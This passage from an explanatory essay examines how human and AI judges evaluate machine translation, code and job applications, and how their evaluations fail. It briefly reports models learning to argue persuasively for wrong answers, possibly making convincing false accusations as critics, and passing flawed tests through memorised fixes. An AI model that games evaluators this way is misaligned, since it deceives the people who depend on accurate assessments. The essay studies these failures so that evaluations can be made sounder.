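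They also collected new rankings from two professional translators and three bilingual researchers, who read each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. For articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translation well above Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it higher, but their gap was little more than a third as large and could have been due to chance.

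Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators as judges and varied how much text they saw. The translators showed no clear preference for the human translation when they compared single sentences for accuracy, but they preferred it when they compared whole articles. Some mistakes show up only when sentences are read together. In a six-sentence article about a phone app, for example, the system called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might look acceptable on its own, but a reader of the whole article would wonder how many apps there were.

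| Change to the evaluation | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Use only originally Chinese text (Toral and colleagues) | No clear difference on text originally in English | Human translation better |
| Use professionals instead of bilingual researchers (Toral and colleagues) | Human ahead, but perhaps by chance | Human clearly better |
| Show whole articles instead of single sentences (Läubli and colleagues) | Machine preferred 49.5% to 41.4%, perhaps by chance | Human preferred 52% to 37% |
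| Ask which is better English, without showing the Chinese (Läubli and colleagues) | Same single-sentence result for accuracy | Human preferred 51% to 32%, even for single sentences |

Hiring professionals wasn't enough by itself. When they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they reached the same verdict as Microsoft's crowd workers. They preferred the human version only when they saw more of the article or judged how well the English read.

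The choice of human translator also mattered. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues from both teams added a second professional translation that an editor had polished heavily. It read well but left things out. For accuracy, professionals who compared whole articles preferred it to the machine's version by only 50 per cent to 41, a difference that could have been chance. A company that compared its system with this translation alone could have claimed parity in accuracy because the human version had become worse.

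These experiments had only four or five judges for each comparison, and they covered only news articles in one pair of languages. They also tested a system from 2018, so they provide little evidence about how well current systems translate. But the main lesson also held for translation from English to Czech. The joint paper reports that a system beat human translators in the 2018 contest. The organisers then switched to original texts and gave judges more context, and in 2019 the human translation beat the same system.

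### Experts against crowd workers on the same scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021) tested the effect of expertise on a larger scale. Crowd workers and professional translators used a 0-to-6 scale to score ten translations of the same Chinese news, two by people and eight by machines. Both groups could see the whole document. The crowd workers' scores placed the human translations second and seventh, while the professionals' scores placed them first and second. The professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd workers gave one, but extra ratings only reduce random error.

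Another group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per sentence. A serious error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, minor punctuation for 0.1, and a hopelessly garbled sentence for 25. The two human translations averaged 3.4 and 3.6 points, and the best machine translation averaged 5.0. In the original contest, crowd workers had ranked one of these human translations last of nine. They had compared the translations with another English translation rather than the Chinese, so their lack of expertise may not explain the whole difference.

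Marking errors also makes judges justify their scores. Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German evaluation included a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as possible. The contest's judges, a mixture of researchers and translators, had ranked it last of ten. The professionals who marked errors ranked it third, behind the two other human translations. A free translation may look wrong to someone who compares it word by word, but a judge who has to point to specific mistakes may find none.

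This method takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing the full ranking reasonably well would take about 950 sentence ratings per system for English to German, and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Professionals using the simple scale produced nearly the same ranking, so detailed marking seems most worthwhile when two systems are close in quality. When the total was fixed at 900 ratings, judging three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave a more accurate ranking than judging longer passages from fewer documents.

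### Help from AI critics

Finding a mistake is often harder than confirming one. A reviewer may overlook a fault in a long program but can quickly check a comment that line 12 fails when the list is empty. An AI system that writes such comments might therefore help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw its criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working without them. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had deliberately made misleading.

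In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code. Their model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, so people are still useful for rejecting the model's mistakes.

The benefit depends on the critic noticing faults that the judge would miss. If both overlook the same error, the judge may only become more confident. If developers reward the critic whenever people find its comments convincing, it could also learn to make convincing false accusations, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to argue for wrong answers.

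### AI judges have tastes of their own

Replacing human judges with AI is cheaper than helping them, but AI judges can be biased too. Inverse Turing Bench uses transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games. Claude Opus 4.6, the best language model that Hager and colleagues tested, picked the human witness 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the people who had played the games. It scored almost the same when it didn't reason at length. Several weaker models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3.5 was right only 40 per cent of the time.

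But the persona that fooled people also misled Opus, so replacing human judges with Opus would give better verdicts overall and still leave the evaluation vulnerable to the same trick. AI judges aren't reliably better than people either, as the test with recorded speech showed.

AI judges can also prefer the style of particular models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) took real CVs and had eleven models write a cover letter for each candidate, with 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Given only the letter, they scored a candidate about one point higher on average if it was written by Gemini 3.5 Flash than if it was written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that an applicant could run on a laptop for free.

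Pagan and colleagues traced this preference partly to readability and to how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. These may be merits in a letter, but they aren't merits of the candidate, whose qualifications were the same whichever model wrote the letter. In the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of which model wrote their letters.

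Averaging the scores of several AI judges wouldn't solve the problem, because the nine evaluators tended to agree on which model had written the best letter for a candidate, and the average would preserve that shared preference. Showing them the CV helped more. The most favoured model's advantage over the average writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, because the evaluators had better evidence about the candidate. Seeing whole articles had helped the professional translators in much the same way.

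### Tests and proofs

A developer can avoid relying on judges' tastes if a computer can check the work. A test can check whether a program returns the right output, and a confident tone won't change the result. But a person has to write the test and can leave gaps in it. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that deletes the whole list will pass, because an empty list counts as sorted.

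Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system has to fix each problem by changing the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The set is called "Verified" because software developers checked the problems and tests beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

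That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. We can't apply the 59.4 per cent to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately audited the ones most likely to be faulty. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the problem description, a good programmer may fail it, while a model that has memorised the published fix will pass.

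Formal proofs are stricter than tests. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. But the computer can't check whether the statement being proved means what people wanted it to mean. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. If the author represents the balance as one of Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the proof is trivial, because in that system 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show what would happen when a customer with £3 tries to withdraw £5.

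Human judgement is therefore still necessary, but people can review the test or the statement instead of every answer. This is usually worthwhile, since one careful review can serve thousands of answers and the reviewer can't be swayed by the system being judged. But a mistake in the test will affect all of those answers, and developers who train a system to pass it will reward any shortcut the mistake allows. Nobody can write a complete test for advice, essays or most conversation.

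### How to check an evaluation

Anyone who relies on judges, human or artificial, can measure how easily they are fooled:

1. Include a weak system that competent judges ought to reject.
2. Give the judges the same answers in different styles, and see whether the scores change.
3. Plant errors in some of the answers, and keep a record of them.
4. Report how many of the planted errors the judges missed in each style, and how often they rejected correct answers.

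Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as the weak system in their tests. A more demanding check of an evaluation method uses several systems whose order is known in advance. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked people to judge stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. They expected to find five preferences, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale showed only two of these. All five appeared when people read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to the other. The check assumes that larger models write better stories, which is plausible but not certain. Even so, a method that misses most of the expected differences is poorly suited to detecting a small new one.

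For the second step, controlling for style statistically takes less work than editing the answers but is less reliable. Each judge should see only one version of an answer, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose of the test.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in practice. Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words of some translations and replaced one judge who did badly on these items. Scrambled text exposes people who aren't reading, but a careful reader could reject all of it and still accept a sentence that gets a festival's name wrong. An evaluation of medical answers should include planted wrong doses as well as nonsense.

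If judges miss 20 of 100 errors in plain answers and 45 of the same 100 in polished ones, the overall miss rate of 32.5 per cent would not show that polish more than doubles the number missed. The evaluator also needs to know how often the judges reject correct answers, since a judge who rejects everything will never miss an error. Small samples can be misleading too. Judges who catch all of 30 planted errors might still miss nearly 10 per cent in the long run.

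Developers should repeat the check after training a system on people's approval, using the new version's own errors. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a miss rate measured on the old version may be much too low for the new one.
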